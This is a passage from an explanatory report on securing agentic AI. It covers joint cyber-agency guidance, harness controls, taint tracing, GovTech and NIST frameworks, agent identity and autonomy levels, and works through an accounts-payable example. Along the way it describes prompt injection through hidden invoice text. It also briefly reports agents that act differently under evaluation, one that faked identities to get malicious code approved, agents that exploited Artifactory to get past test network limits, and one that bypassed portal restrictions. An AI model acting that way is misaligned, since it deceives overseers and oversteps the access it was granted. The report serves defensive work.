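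Later, an attacker compromises the scheduling component. Because the agent still relies on the stored decision, the attacker can reach sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. This agent is poorly separated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too, steals data and manipulates payments.

The agencies recommend a control for each lapse. The organisation should verify outside components before using them and keep a register of trusted ones. It should check identity and authorisation for every request through a central "policy decision point", a service that decides whether to allow an action. It should also isolate agents from one another, so that an attacker who controls one can't easily reach the others.

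The timing of a permission check can matter a lot. Suppose the accounts-payable company receives a suspicious invoice and withdraws the agent's permission to change bank details at 10:00. The agent's next change fails if the supplier database checks permissions on every request, but if the database stored them at 08:00 for the whole day, the agent can keep making changes until midnight. Even checking every request cannot stop misuse that the recorded permissions allow. If the scheduling component's broad access had still been on record, the policy service would have approved each of the attacker's requests.

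### Privilege and identity

The agencies want an agent's privileges to be short-lived as well as narrow. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and extra rights granted for part of a task should expire when that part is done. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. A key for the weekly payment run might then exist for ten minutes instead of all year, so anyone who stole it would have little time to use it.

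Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another, any permission it passes on should have an expiry time, and the organisation should record the chain of grants.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a trusted registry. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. This would catch an old test agent that still had a working login.

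The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected code. This would detect an attacker replacing an agent's software but not a prompt injection, such as hidden text in an invoice, which changes what the agent does without changing its code.

### Design and testing

Developers should put controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and define the permitted sequence of steps so that the agent can't plan actions outside its task. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In accounts payable, one agent could read invoices but not make payments, and a second could make payments without seeing the original emails. Hidden text might still lead the first agent to pass on a false account number, so the second should pay only the account already on file.

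Some of the recommendations are prompt-layer controls, such as giving the model a clear order of priority among its instructions. The agencies acknowledge that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives, so they also recommend hard constraints, such as lists of forbidden actions and limits built into the interfaces agents use to reach other systems.

Testing should include attacks, unusual cases and different levels of autonomy. But agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and small changes in wording can alter the outcome. The agencies warn that these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, which is a strong reason to limit the damage it can do even after it passes.

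### Monitoring and human approval

The agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory and privilege changes, as well as its final output. Several independent monitoring systems should check the agent's reports against system logs. For example, if an agent reports that it updated a supplier's telephone number but the database shows a new account number, the mismatch should raise an alert.

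The agencies also acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that logs are often long and repetitive. If the accounts-payable agent wrote 30 log entries for each of its 1,000 monthly invoices, a clerk who spent five seconds on each entry would need about 42 hours a month to read them, so software has to do most of the reading. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, without waiting for a supervisor to notice the problem.

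The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility when deciding what approval to require. They suggest letting several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and requiring a human as well when the stakes are high. Joint approval by agents would leave the clerk fewer requests to review, but agents built on the same model may all accept the same forged invoice. In the agencies' structural scenario, agents accept each other's invented results as true. A fixed check of the invoice against the purchase order would be more dependable than a second agent's opinion.

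An agent can also try to manipulate the human approver. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the project's human maintainer to approve it. The six agencies give no specific advice on consent fatigue or on checking whether reviewers are paying attention, both of which IMDA and Microsoft address in some way.

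### Staged deployment

An agent should start with limited access and autonomy, and the organisation should extend them as it learns how the agent behaves. If the agent fails, the organisation should reduce its access or autonomy. The company could first let its agent read invoices and flag errors, then draft ledger entries, and later write entries that are easy to correct.

The agencies set no minimum period or accuracy score for moving between stages. This avoids the arbitrary thresholds of the Agentic Trust Framework, but a manager under pressure to expand the agent's use has no fixed standard to cite. A period without incidents is also weak evidence that the agent can withstand attacks. If nobody sends a hostile invoice for eight weeks, the company learns almost nothing about how the agent handles one, so the company should send some itself before each expansion.

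### How strong the wording is

Most of the specific controls are direct instructions under the heading "Recommended best practices". The agencies choose firmer words for some than for others.

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | "should only use" |
| Broad or unrestricted access | "never granting" |
| High-impact actions without human approval | "Prevent" |
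| Agents changing their own privileges | "Prohibit" |
| Other solutions for repetitive tasks | "should also consider" |
| Isolating agents | "where possible" |
| Governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight | "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites" |

The agencies use "must" for general duties, such as anticipating what could go wrong. In its launch notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that deployments "need to enforce" strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. These differences in wording help a company set priorities, because the agencies are much stricter about an agent that can raise its own privileges than about one that isn't fully isolated.

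### Why the harness is the place to enforce limits

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) first wrote about harnesses as a source of capability. Its update, which Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* dates to 13 July, listed tool use, planning, output checks and coordination between agents among a harness's functions. The agency argued that a good harness with mid-tier models could match the best models at cyber security work. One of its examples, Microsoft's MDASH, coordinates more than 100 agents to find software vulnerabilities. The agency consulted Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cisco, whose products appear in the update, so their views may have influenced its optimism.

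The Australian Signals Directorate's September guidance explains how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk, according to the agency's announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* gives the agency's reason for concern in its headline, and its summary line reads "Urges harness controls." *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, calls the harness the "runtime layer" of agentic AI, the part that operates while the agent works.

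The case for enforcing limits there rests on how models process text. In SQL injection, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model, however, receives its instructions and data such as an invoice as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes the British agency as saying that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting a complete fix.

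If a filter and a well-trained model together stop 99% of hidden instructions, and an attacker sends 100 different invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Repeated attempts don't weaken a missing permission. The harness can refuse every request from the model to change a supplier's account number, because it checks the requested action and not the wording that led to it. Approval gates belong in the harness for the same reason, and the clerk's decision should reach the harness through a channel the model can't write to.

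The joint guidance from May contains many controls that a company can enforce this way. The table lists some of them by the point at which the harness would apply them.

| Point in the process | Control from the joint guidance | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Before text reaches the model | Validate and filter inputs | Reject an invoice file that contains hidden text |
| When the model requests a tool | Allow only approved tools and check authorisation for each request | Refuse a payment to a supplier who isn't on file |
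| Before a high-impact action | Require human approval | Hold a change of bank details |
| When a tool returns a result | Check the response for unsafe instructions | Remove a command hidden in a tax-number lookup |
| Throughout the run | Limit the rate of actions and restrict permissions after unusual behaviour | Withdraw the payment tool after a sudden burst of requests |

The input filter and the check on tool responses are the weakest of these controls, because both have to recognise hostile text. The others rely on facts such as a supplier's number, a recorded approval or a count of requests.

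A harness is also software and can have flaws. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to the risks of capable agents after OpenAI's models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their cyber capabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the test's controls were meant to prevent direct internet access, but the agents got around them by exploiting vulnerabilities in Artifactory, an internal service that manages software packages. The limit was enforced outside the models, but they could reach a service that gave them a way past it. A company should therefore patch the harness and every service the agent can contact, and test them with simulated attacks. The payment system should also make its own checks in case the harness fails.

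In another incident described by the magazine, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident on 18 June. The magazine recommends that a policy layer outside the model make and record each authorisation decision, and that the organisation be able to see any attempt to find another route after a refusal. In accounts payable, the harness could suspend the agent after a refused change of bank details and alert a supervisor before the agent tries anything else.

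## Singapore's security addendum and GovTech's capability-based controls

A company that enforces limits in the harness still has to decide which limits its agent needs and where to put them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI and GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework both help with that choice. Singapore's national governance framework refers readers to both agencies for technical controls.

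### The addendum and its consultation

The addendum extends two 2024 documents on securing AI systems in general, the Guidelines and the Companion Guide. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the Guidelines set out basic security principles, and the Companion Guide adds practical measures that system owners, the people responsible for an AI system, may consider. Baker McKenzie notes that the agency intends readers to use the addendum alongside both. A company that read only the addendum could miss basic measures that apply to any AI system.

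Rajah & Tann Asia says oversight and accountability are particular concerns with agents, which can plan, act, criticise their own work and try again. For example, an ordinary accounts payable program that can't match an invoice to a purchase order stops and reports an error. An agent might keep trying other orders until one fits, and the clerk might see only the completed payment.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2025) consulted on the draft addendum from 22 October until the end of December. Josephine Teo announced the consultation at Singapore International Cyber Week. The agency developed the addendum with industry, other parts of government and international partners. Its web page for the final version of June 2026 still has the phrase "for public consultation" in the summary line, so a reader could easily mistake that version for the draft. A company that chose its controls from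 the draft should check them against the June text.

In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), CrowdStrike supported the draft's attention to risk and to the whole life of a system. It also welcomed the draft's "capability-centric" approach, which GovTech's framework shares. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its support is only weak evidence that the controls would work.

### Taint tracing

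Taint tracing, which IMDA recommends for following untrusted data through an agent system, is older than AI agents. For example, the programming language Perl has a mode that marks all data from outside the program as tainted, along with anything the program computes from it. Perl blocks tainted data from risky operations, such as running a system command, until the program has checked it.

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace each value separately. For example, the supplier's name on an invoice goes into the name field and doesn't affect the account number. A language model doesn't keep its inputs separate, so a sentence hidden in the name field can affect any value the model produces. Once the model has read an outsider's text, the analyst therefore has to treat all its output as tainted.

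For an agent, the tracing has four steps:

1. Map the workflow, including everything the agent reads, everything it stores and every action it can take.
2. Mark the inputs that an outsider can write or alter.
3. Follow each of these inputs through the model, and through any storage, to the actions that could do serious damage.
4. Put a control on each path, at a point that the outsider's text can't influence.

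Suppose the accounts-payable company marks two inputs as untrusted: suppliers' emails, including attached invoices, and the results of an outside tax-number lookup. It treats four actions as sensitive: making a payment, changing a supplier's record, saving a note to memory and replying to an email. It leaves ledger entries off the sensitive list because they are easy to correct. The table traces the emails.

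| Path from the email | Possible damage | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Through the model to a payment | The company pays a forged invoice | The harness matches the invoice to a purchase order before it releases the payment |
| Through the model to the supplier's record, then to later payments | Every later payment goes to a thief | A clerk telephones the supplier before the change takes effect |
| Through the model to a saved note, then to later sessions | A planted "rule" changes how the agent treats other invoices | A clerk confirms the note before the harness stores it |
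| Through the model to a reply | The agent sends one supplier's prices to another | The harness sends a fixed acknowledgement instead of the model's text |

The path through the supplier's record is the easiest to overlook. The agent can edit that record, so once a false account number gets in, a rule that the agent may pay only accounts on file will allow payments to the thief. The rule looks safe because it relies on the company's own data.

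The clerk's phone call has a similar weakness. If the agent can edit suppliers' telephone numbers, an attacker could have it change the number and then answer the clerk's call. The company therefore has to protect the telephone number as carefully as the account number. Someone who examined only the approval gate could miss this, because the gate would work as intended.

Tracing also shows how quickly the number of paths grows. The model connects every input to every action, so two untrusted inputs and four sensitive actions make eight direct paths. If the company adds web search, the number rises to 15, because search adds both an untrusted input and a sensitive action. Searching is a sensitive action because a query can carry confidential data out of the company.

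The company can cover all 15 paths with five controls by placing one immediately before each sensitive action. Filtering the three inputs instead would take only three controls, but anything a filter missed could reach all five actions.

If an agent reads outsiders' text in every session, its output will be tainted almost all the time, so the trace marks nearly every action as suspect and doesn't show which to deal with first. Splitting the work between an agent that reads and an agent that pays reduces the problem, provided the reading agent can pass on only a few values in fixed formats, such as an amount and an order number. Numbers can't contain instructions, though the amount may still be false.

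Taint tracing also misses failures that don't begin with untrusted data. It wouldn't reveal that the agent might misread £1,500 as £15,000 or, if the company had marked employees' requests as trusted, that an employee might give it a harmful order. MAESTRO's layer-by-layer analysis covers more, including servers and logs, but takes more work.

### From capabilities to controls

GovTech's framework helps companies choose controls by linking them to an agent's capabilities, meaning the kinds of thing it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents it as a technical governance framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of agents. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, and Lee is at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

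GovTech's capability-based approach covers tasks such as running code, using the internet and changing files. Starting from capabilities lets an organisation analyse very different agents in the same way. For example, a programming assistant and an agent that analyses survey data have different users and purposes, but if both can run code, either could run a malicious script.

A tool's name may not show every capability it gives an agent. For example, an agent with a "report builder" that works by running small scripts can run code. A company should therefore list what each tool and permission makes possible, including abilities the agent has never used.

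Khoo and colleagues identify three sources of risk in an agent system: its components, its design and its capabilities. In accounts payable, a model that misreads amounts would be a component problem, and letting one agent both check and pay invoices would be a design problem. The power to make payments is a capability, and it increases the losses that the other two problems can cause. If the agent could only read invoices, a misread amount would produce a wrong report, which a clerk could correct before any money moved.

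The framework links each source of risk to specific risks, and each risk to technical controls. The table gives hypothetical examples for three capabilities.

| Capability | Risk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The agent runs a malicious script from a downloaded file | Run all code in a sandbox with no network connection |
| Sending messages | The agent sends a confidential file to an outsider | Allow only recipients on an approved list |
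| Making payments | The agent pays the same invoice twice | Have the payment system reject repeated invoice numbers |

To choose controls, an organisation can list its agent's capabilities, look up the linked risks, assess how serious each one is in its own setting, and then select from the linked controls. A government agency whose agent only summarises public documents could ignore all three rows of the table. If the agency later let the agent email the summaries to citizens, it would need to consider the row on messages.

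The links also let a team trace a control back to the risk it addresses. If a developer asks why the agent has to run code in an inconvenient sandbox, the security team can point to that risk. If the agent later loses the ability to run code, the team can see that the sandbox may no longer be necessary. Without these links, a company may keep controls it doesn't need, or remove one because nobody remembers its purpose.

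The assessment in the middle matters because a capability doesn't determine how much is at stake. An agent that gives £20 refunds and one that pays £200,000 invoices can both make payments. Applying the same controls to both would put either unnecessary checks on the small refunds or too few on the large payments.

Capabilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can read personnel files but can't send anything is fairly safe, as is one that can send messages but has no access to confidential data, but an agent that can do both could leak the files. A company that assessed capabilities one at a time might approve both and miss the risk of combining them. Taint tracing would help by showing the route from an outsider's email, through the model, to a message containing the files.

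Khoo and colleagues claim that the framework enables rapid innovation while "ensuring the safe, secure, and responsible deployment" of agents. That claim is too strong for any method of choosing controls, since a company can choose the right control and set it up badly. For example, if the approved list of recipients included every address at a large email provider, the control on messages would offer almost no protection.

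The framework is open source, so companies can adapt it. For example, a company whose agents operate warehouse machinery could add that capability, the risk of injuring someone, and a control such as a physical stop button.

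## NIST's control overlays and work on agent identity

GovTech's framework starts from an agent's capabilities, whereas NIST starts from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls for computer systems. NIST's overlays for agents are still only a plan. Most of what it has published about agents deals with their identity and authority, and that work is also unfinished.

### What is draft and what is final

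An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Older documents keep their titles, so anyone searching for this work needs both sets of terms.

NIST's related work includes the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for cases where an agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or evaluation. The practices are for developers of frontier models, not companies that buy agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response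 Road Map* covers a workshop report in which NIST describes plans for further guidance on agent incidents and logging.

| Item | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper on the control overlays | 14 August 2025 | Concept paper |
| Cyber AI Profile | 16 December 2025 | Initial preliminary draft |
| Overlay for predictive AI | 8 January 2026 | Outline for discussion |
| Overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | – | Planned, no draft on the project page |
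| Paper on agent identity and authorisation | 5 February 2026 | Draft concept paper |
| Two blog posts on agent identity | 27 August and 27 October 2026 | Published, informal |
| Incident practices for training and evaluation | October 2026 | Published, voluntary |
| Practice guide on agent identity | – | Planned |

### How an overlay works

SP 800-53 has far more controls than most systems need, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts one of these baselines to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements (optional additions that strengthen a control) and extra guidance.

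In the January outline, NIST (2026) builds each overlay in three steps. It matches known attacks on AI systems to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors controls to the use in question. Tailoring can change a control's requirement, fill in a value the catalogue leaves open, or add to the control's explanatory text, called the "discussion".

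The outline covers 11 example controls. NIST adds discussion to all of them and fills in an open value for one, but does not change any of their requirements. At this stage, the overlay is mostly advice on how to apply existing controls to AI.

NIST assumes that an organisation using an overlay already has the moderate baseline in place, although it has asked reviewers whether this assumption is reasonable. A small company without that baseline couldn't secure its accounts-payable agent by following an overlay alone, because the overlay would leave out much of the ordinary security that the baseline provides.

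### From the catalogue to the overlay

NIST has not yet published agent-specific wording to compare with the catalogue. The closest text is in the January outline, which covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants.

The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, limits users and the programs acting for them to the access their assigned tasks require. The outline keeps that requirement and explains that it also applies to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It suggests giving each automated service its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the permissions of people and the software acting for them to change over the system's life.

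For accounts payable, this supports giving the agent its own login but doesn't specify what the agent may do once logged in. NIST wrote the passage mainly to protect a model and its data from unauthorised access. An agent overlay would also have to cover harmful actions by an agent with authorised access, such as paying a forged invoice.

RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, lets each organisation decide how often to scan, and an overlay can fill in that value. The outline proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the organisation's risk assessment. An agent overlay could sensibly also require scanning when a new tool or MCP server is connected.

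A third example would work poorly for agents. For SI-3(8), the control enhancement on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". But the UK's NCSC warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. An invoice that asks the agent to "use our new account number" contains no system command, so this check would let it through.

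The outline is less helpful on audit records and separation of duties. NIST lists event logging (AU-2) and the review of audit records (AU-6) as candidates for the overlay but hasn't written their tailored text. Separation of duties (AC-5), which stops one person from controlling a whole sensitive process, isn't on the list. The omission means little, because NIST calls the list incomplete and the moderate baseline already contains that control. But the catalogue describes this control in terms of individuals' duties. If one agent changes bank details and another makes payments, an overlay would need to explain whether they are separate enough when both run on the same model and are vulnerable to the same hidden instruction.

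### The planned agent overlays

NIST proposes two agent use cases. According to Digital Health Insights' summary of the concept paper, the single-agent case covers tools such as enterprise copilots and coding assistants that can act autonomously inside a company. In the multi-agent case, several agents coordinate on a complex workflow. The accounts-payable agent is a single-agent case, but it would become a multi-agent case if the company split its work between an agent that reads invoices and one that pays them.

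Both cases will share one volume, NISTIR 8605D, the last of five in NIST's planned order. The schedule has already slipped. NIST first aimed to release a public draft for one use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first drafts to the April–June quarter of 2026. On 20 October the project page still had only the outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

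Until NIST publishes the agent volume, a company can apply the method to a control it already has, like AC-6, by writing down what the control means for its own agent, such as which supplier fields the agent may edit and when its access expires. It would then have to compare its wording with NIST's when the volume comes out.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The AI Agent Standards Initiative concerns standards for the whole industry rather than controls inside one company. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced it as a programme of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST since renamed for super intelligence. The initiative aims for agents to act securely on users' behalf and work together across different systems.

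NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its first line of work as helping industry develop standards by holding technical meetings and studying where existing standards fall short. The page also gives "cementing U.S. dominance" in the technology as a goal, so security isn't the programme's only purpose. The accounts-payable company would benefit indirectly. If payment systems and agent vendors adopted the same standards, the company could replace its agent without rebuilding the permission checks.

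In January 2026, the same centre asked the public how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Several companies wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. The respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that the identity systems organisations have installed fall short of the detailed results people expect.

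### Identifying an agent

A separate NIST body, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to build one for agents. The paper mostly lists questions and candidate standards, so a company can't comply with it.

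NIST wants access systems to be able to tell an agent from a person. It asks which details an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should last or exist only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. One candidate is SPIFFE, a framework that gives a running program a cryptographic identity it can present to other systems. Another, SCIM, automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems. With SCIM, retiring an accounts-payable agent could remove its accounts from the ledger and the payment system together.

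Giving the agent a new identity for every invoice would limit what a thief could do with a stolen credential, but it would split its history across 1,000 identities a month. The company could instead keep one permanent identity for the agent and issue temporary credentials under it.

Many companies skip this step and give the agent a person's password. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, dated 27 August by Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, criticises this because nobody can then tell who acted. Running an agent under an employee's local account causes the same problem.

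### Delegating a user's authority

An agent with its own identity still needs someone to give it authority. Booth and colleagues' main candidate for doing this is OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens. MCP already uses it. In accounts payable, the finance manager would sign in and agree to let the agent make payments. An authorisation server would issue the agent a token, a digital pass that carries those permissions. The agent would present the token with each request, and the payment system would check it before sending money.

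Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it. NIST's August post therefore points to DPoP, an extension that makes the sender prove it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

Traditional tokens also tend to be broad. Permission to "make payments" covers any supplier and any amount. An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can narrow that to, say, £640 to one supplier for one invoice. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the original authority along a chain of agents so that permissions shrink with each delegation. If the finance manager could approve payments up to £10,000 and let the accounts-payable agent approve up to £2,000, that agent couldn't let a helper approve £5,000. Microsoft's call for verified identity between agents addresses a different part of the problem, since a verified helper can still have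 too much authority.

Booth and colleagues leave some hard questions open, including how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how to handle data that an agent combines from several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to ask the agent for a summary of spending, while the agent draws on salary records that the clerk can't open. Checking the agent's access to each source wouldn't show whether the clerk may see the combined answer.

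NIST warns that even an agent delegated strictly limited access may find an abandoned key and use it to gain more, so the company has to clean up old keys throughout its systems.

### What an audit trail should prove

Booth and colleagues want logs that nobody can secretly alter and that link each action to an agent and to the human who authorised it. They call the goal non-repudiation, meaning that a person can't later deny having authorised an action. They also want to track the prompts and data that influenced the agent. For a change of bank details, the record might look like this:

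| What the record should establish | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The accounts-payable agent, under its own identity |
| On whose behalf | The finance manager |
| With what authority | Permission to edit one supplier's record until 14:10 |
| On the basis of what data | An email received at 09:12 |
| Who approved it | The clerk, at 14:02 |
| What changed | The old and new account numbers |

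Such a record would let an investigator trace a diverted payment back to the email, but it wouldn't prove that the email was genuine or that the clerk checked it. In its August post, NIST similarly warns that users who habitually click "allow" undermine the accountability that approval is meant to provide.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to log an agent's intent. This is harder than logging its actions, because a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence. The tool call and the permission that allowed it are more reliable.

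NIST's latest step was to publish ten design principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, keep its access minimal and temporary, and require a record that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the project is still accepting comments, now on a rolling basis.

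### Objections in the public comments

In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the identity paper. The objections discussed here come from only a few of them, and some of the respondents promote their own standards or products.

Aegis Labs (2026) argues that existing identity systems are inadequate for agents because they were built for people and service accounts, whereas agents are a third kind of actor that needs its own authorisation model. NIST replies, in effect, that existing methods of delegation can handle many uses, and its October principles do give agents a distinct identity. The disagreement is mainly about what happens after login. A reader's comment under the August post, which isn't a formal response, explains the difficulty well: an agent can change tools or delegate work until it is no longer serving the original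 purpose, even though every individual permission was valid. The finance manager might authorise the agent to resolve a late payment, and the agent might decide to do so by editing the supplier's account number. Narrow tokens would prevent that edit only if someone had thought to exclude it.

*NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), written for the password-manager company 1Password, treats agent identity as several problems, including enrolling an agent, verifying what it is and logging it in. A company could solve the login problem and still register a malicious agent as a trusted one.

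The paper's scope also drew criticism. Booth and colleagues cover agents inside an organisation and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. astral100, in *Re*, accepts the enterprise standards but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one company's central registry. Leaving out external agents matters for accounts payable once a supplier's own billing agent sends the invoices. Starting with internal agents is still reasonable, because a company controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

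The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes that agents earn a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive settings. Identifying an agent is indeed not enough, since a correctly identified agent can still pay a forged invoice. But the six cyber agencies doubt that anyone can reliably validate an agent's security, and a certificate would depend on that validation. A certificate might also encourage a company to grant an agent wider permissions than it otherwise would.

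NIST has done least to answer the objection about timing. In comments on the separate request about agent security, an industry coalition warned that static or rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep up with agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Rolling feedback helps the identity project, but a company deploying an agent before 2027 will probably have to do so without a final NIST overlay.

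## How the frameworks grade autonomy

Companies don't have to wait for NIST to decide how much freedom to give an agent, because several grading schemes already exist. Most run in a few steps from close supervision to independence, but they grade different things. Singapore's levels describe how involved a person is. Dayos and Microsoft grade the action by the harm it could do, and the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework grades the agent by its record. The World Economic Forum's May 2026 playbook, *AI Agents in Action*, combines the last two approaches. It sorts an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and lets the company widen the agent's authority as evidence accumulates.

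| Source | What it sorts | Scale | What decides the place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Human involvement | Four levels | The company's choice |
| Dayos | Types of task | Three tiers | Severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step |
| Microsoft | Actions | Stricter approval as the stakes rise | Reversibility and blast radius |
| Agentic Trust Framework | Agents | Intern, Junior, Senior, Principal | Time served, accuracy, security tests, business value, incidents and sign-off |
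| World Economic Forum playbook | Actions within one deployment | Permitted, conditional, prohibited | Consequences, then evidence from tests and live use |
| Six cyber agencies | Actions, and stages of deployment | Left to the organisation | Impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| MAESTRO | Threats | Layers of the system | Where the threat arises |
| Singapore's security addendum | Routes that untrusted data can take | A map rather than a scale | Where outsiders' text can reach |
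| GovTech | Risks and controls | Linked to capabilities | What the agent can do |
| NIST | Systems | Low, moderate or high impact | Harm from a failure |

Of the other documents, the six agencies' guidance comes closest to grading autonomy, because it advises organisations to extend an agent's access and autonomy in stages. The methods in the last four rows serve other purposes, such as identifying where an attack could start or which controls a capability requires.

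### The source of Singapore's levels

IMDA's four levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Feng et al. define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

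| User's role | How the work proceeds | IMDA's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | Agent and human collaborate |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences; the user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over | None |
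| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action | Agent operates, human approves |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes |

Feng and colleagues take one research agent through all five levels with the same model, tools and request, to show that an agent's level of autonomy doesn't depend on its capability. At the first level, the user runs the project and the agent suggests search terms. At the fourth, the agent chooses its own sources and data, and interrupts the user only for things like a login or to confirm the report's format. At the fifth, it delivers a finished report.

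IMDA dropped the consultant level and merged part of that role into the collaborator level, where a person can pause the agent and request a change, or take over. IMDA cites the essay where it lists the levels but doesn't discuss the difference there. Approval doesn't replace the consultant's role. Suppose 30 suppliers offer discounts for early payment and the company can't afford to pay them all early. A consultant could tell the agent to favour small suppliers, while an approver would see only the agent's finished list and accept or reject it.

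IMDA also changed the first level. In Feng and colleagues' version, the operator plans the work and the agent waits for a request. IMDA instead has the operator review and approve every action, so the agent could plan the whole job.

The change from "user" to "human" matters more, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. If a supervising agent approved every payment, the paying agent could count as having an approver on their scale even though no person saw the payments. Under IMDA's wording, it would count as having no human approval. A vendor that advertises a "level 4" agent should therefore say whose scale it is using and who or what approves the agent's actions.

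### Authority and autonomy

IMDA cites the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), an earlier paper in the same series as the playbook, as the source of its distinction between action-space and autonomy. The Forum published the paper with the consulting firm Capgemini on 27 November 2025. IMDA gives "authority", the Forum's term, as another name for action-space. In the Forum's paper, authority ranges from read-only access to full administrative control, and autonomy ranges from answering a user's questions to planning and acting independently. In an article the next month, the World Economic Forum (2025) gives a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of medium autonomy and low authority, because it finds its own way around the house but can only clean the floor.

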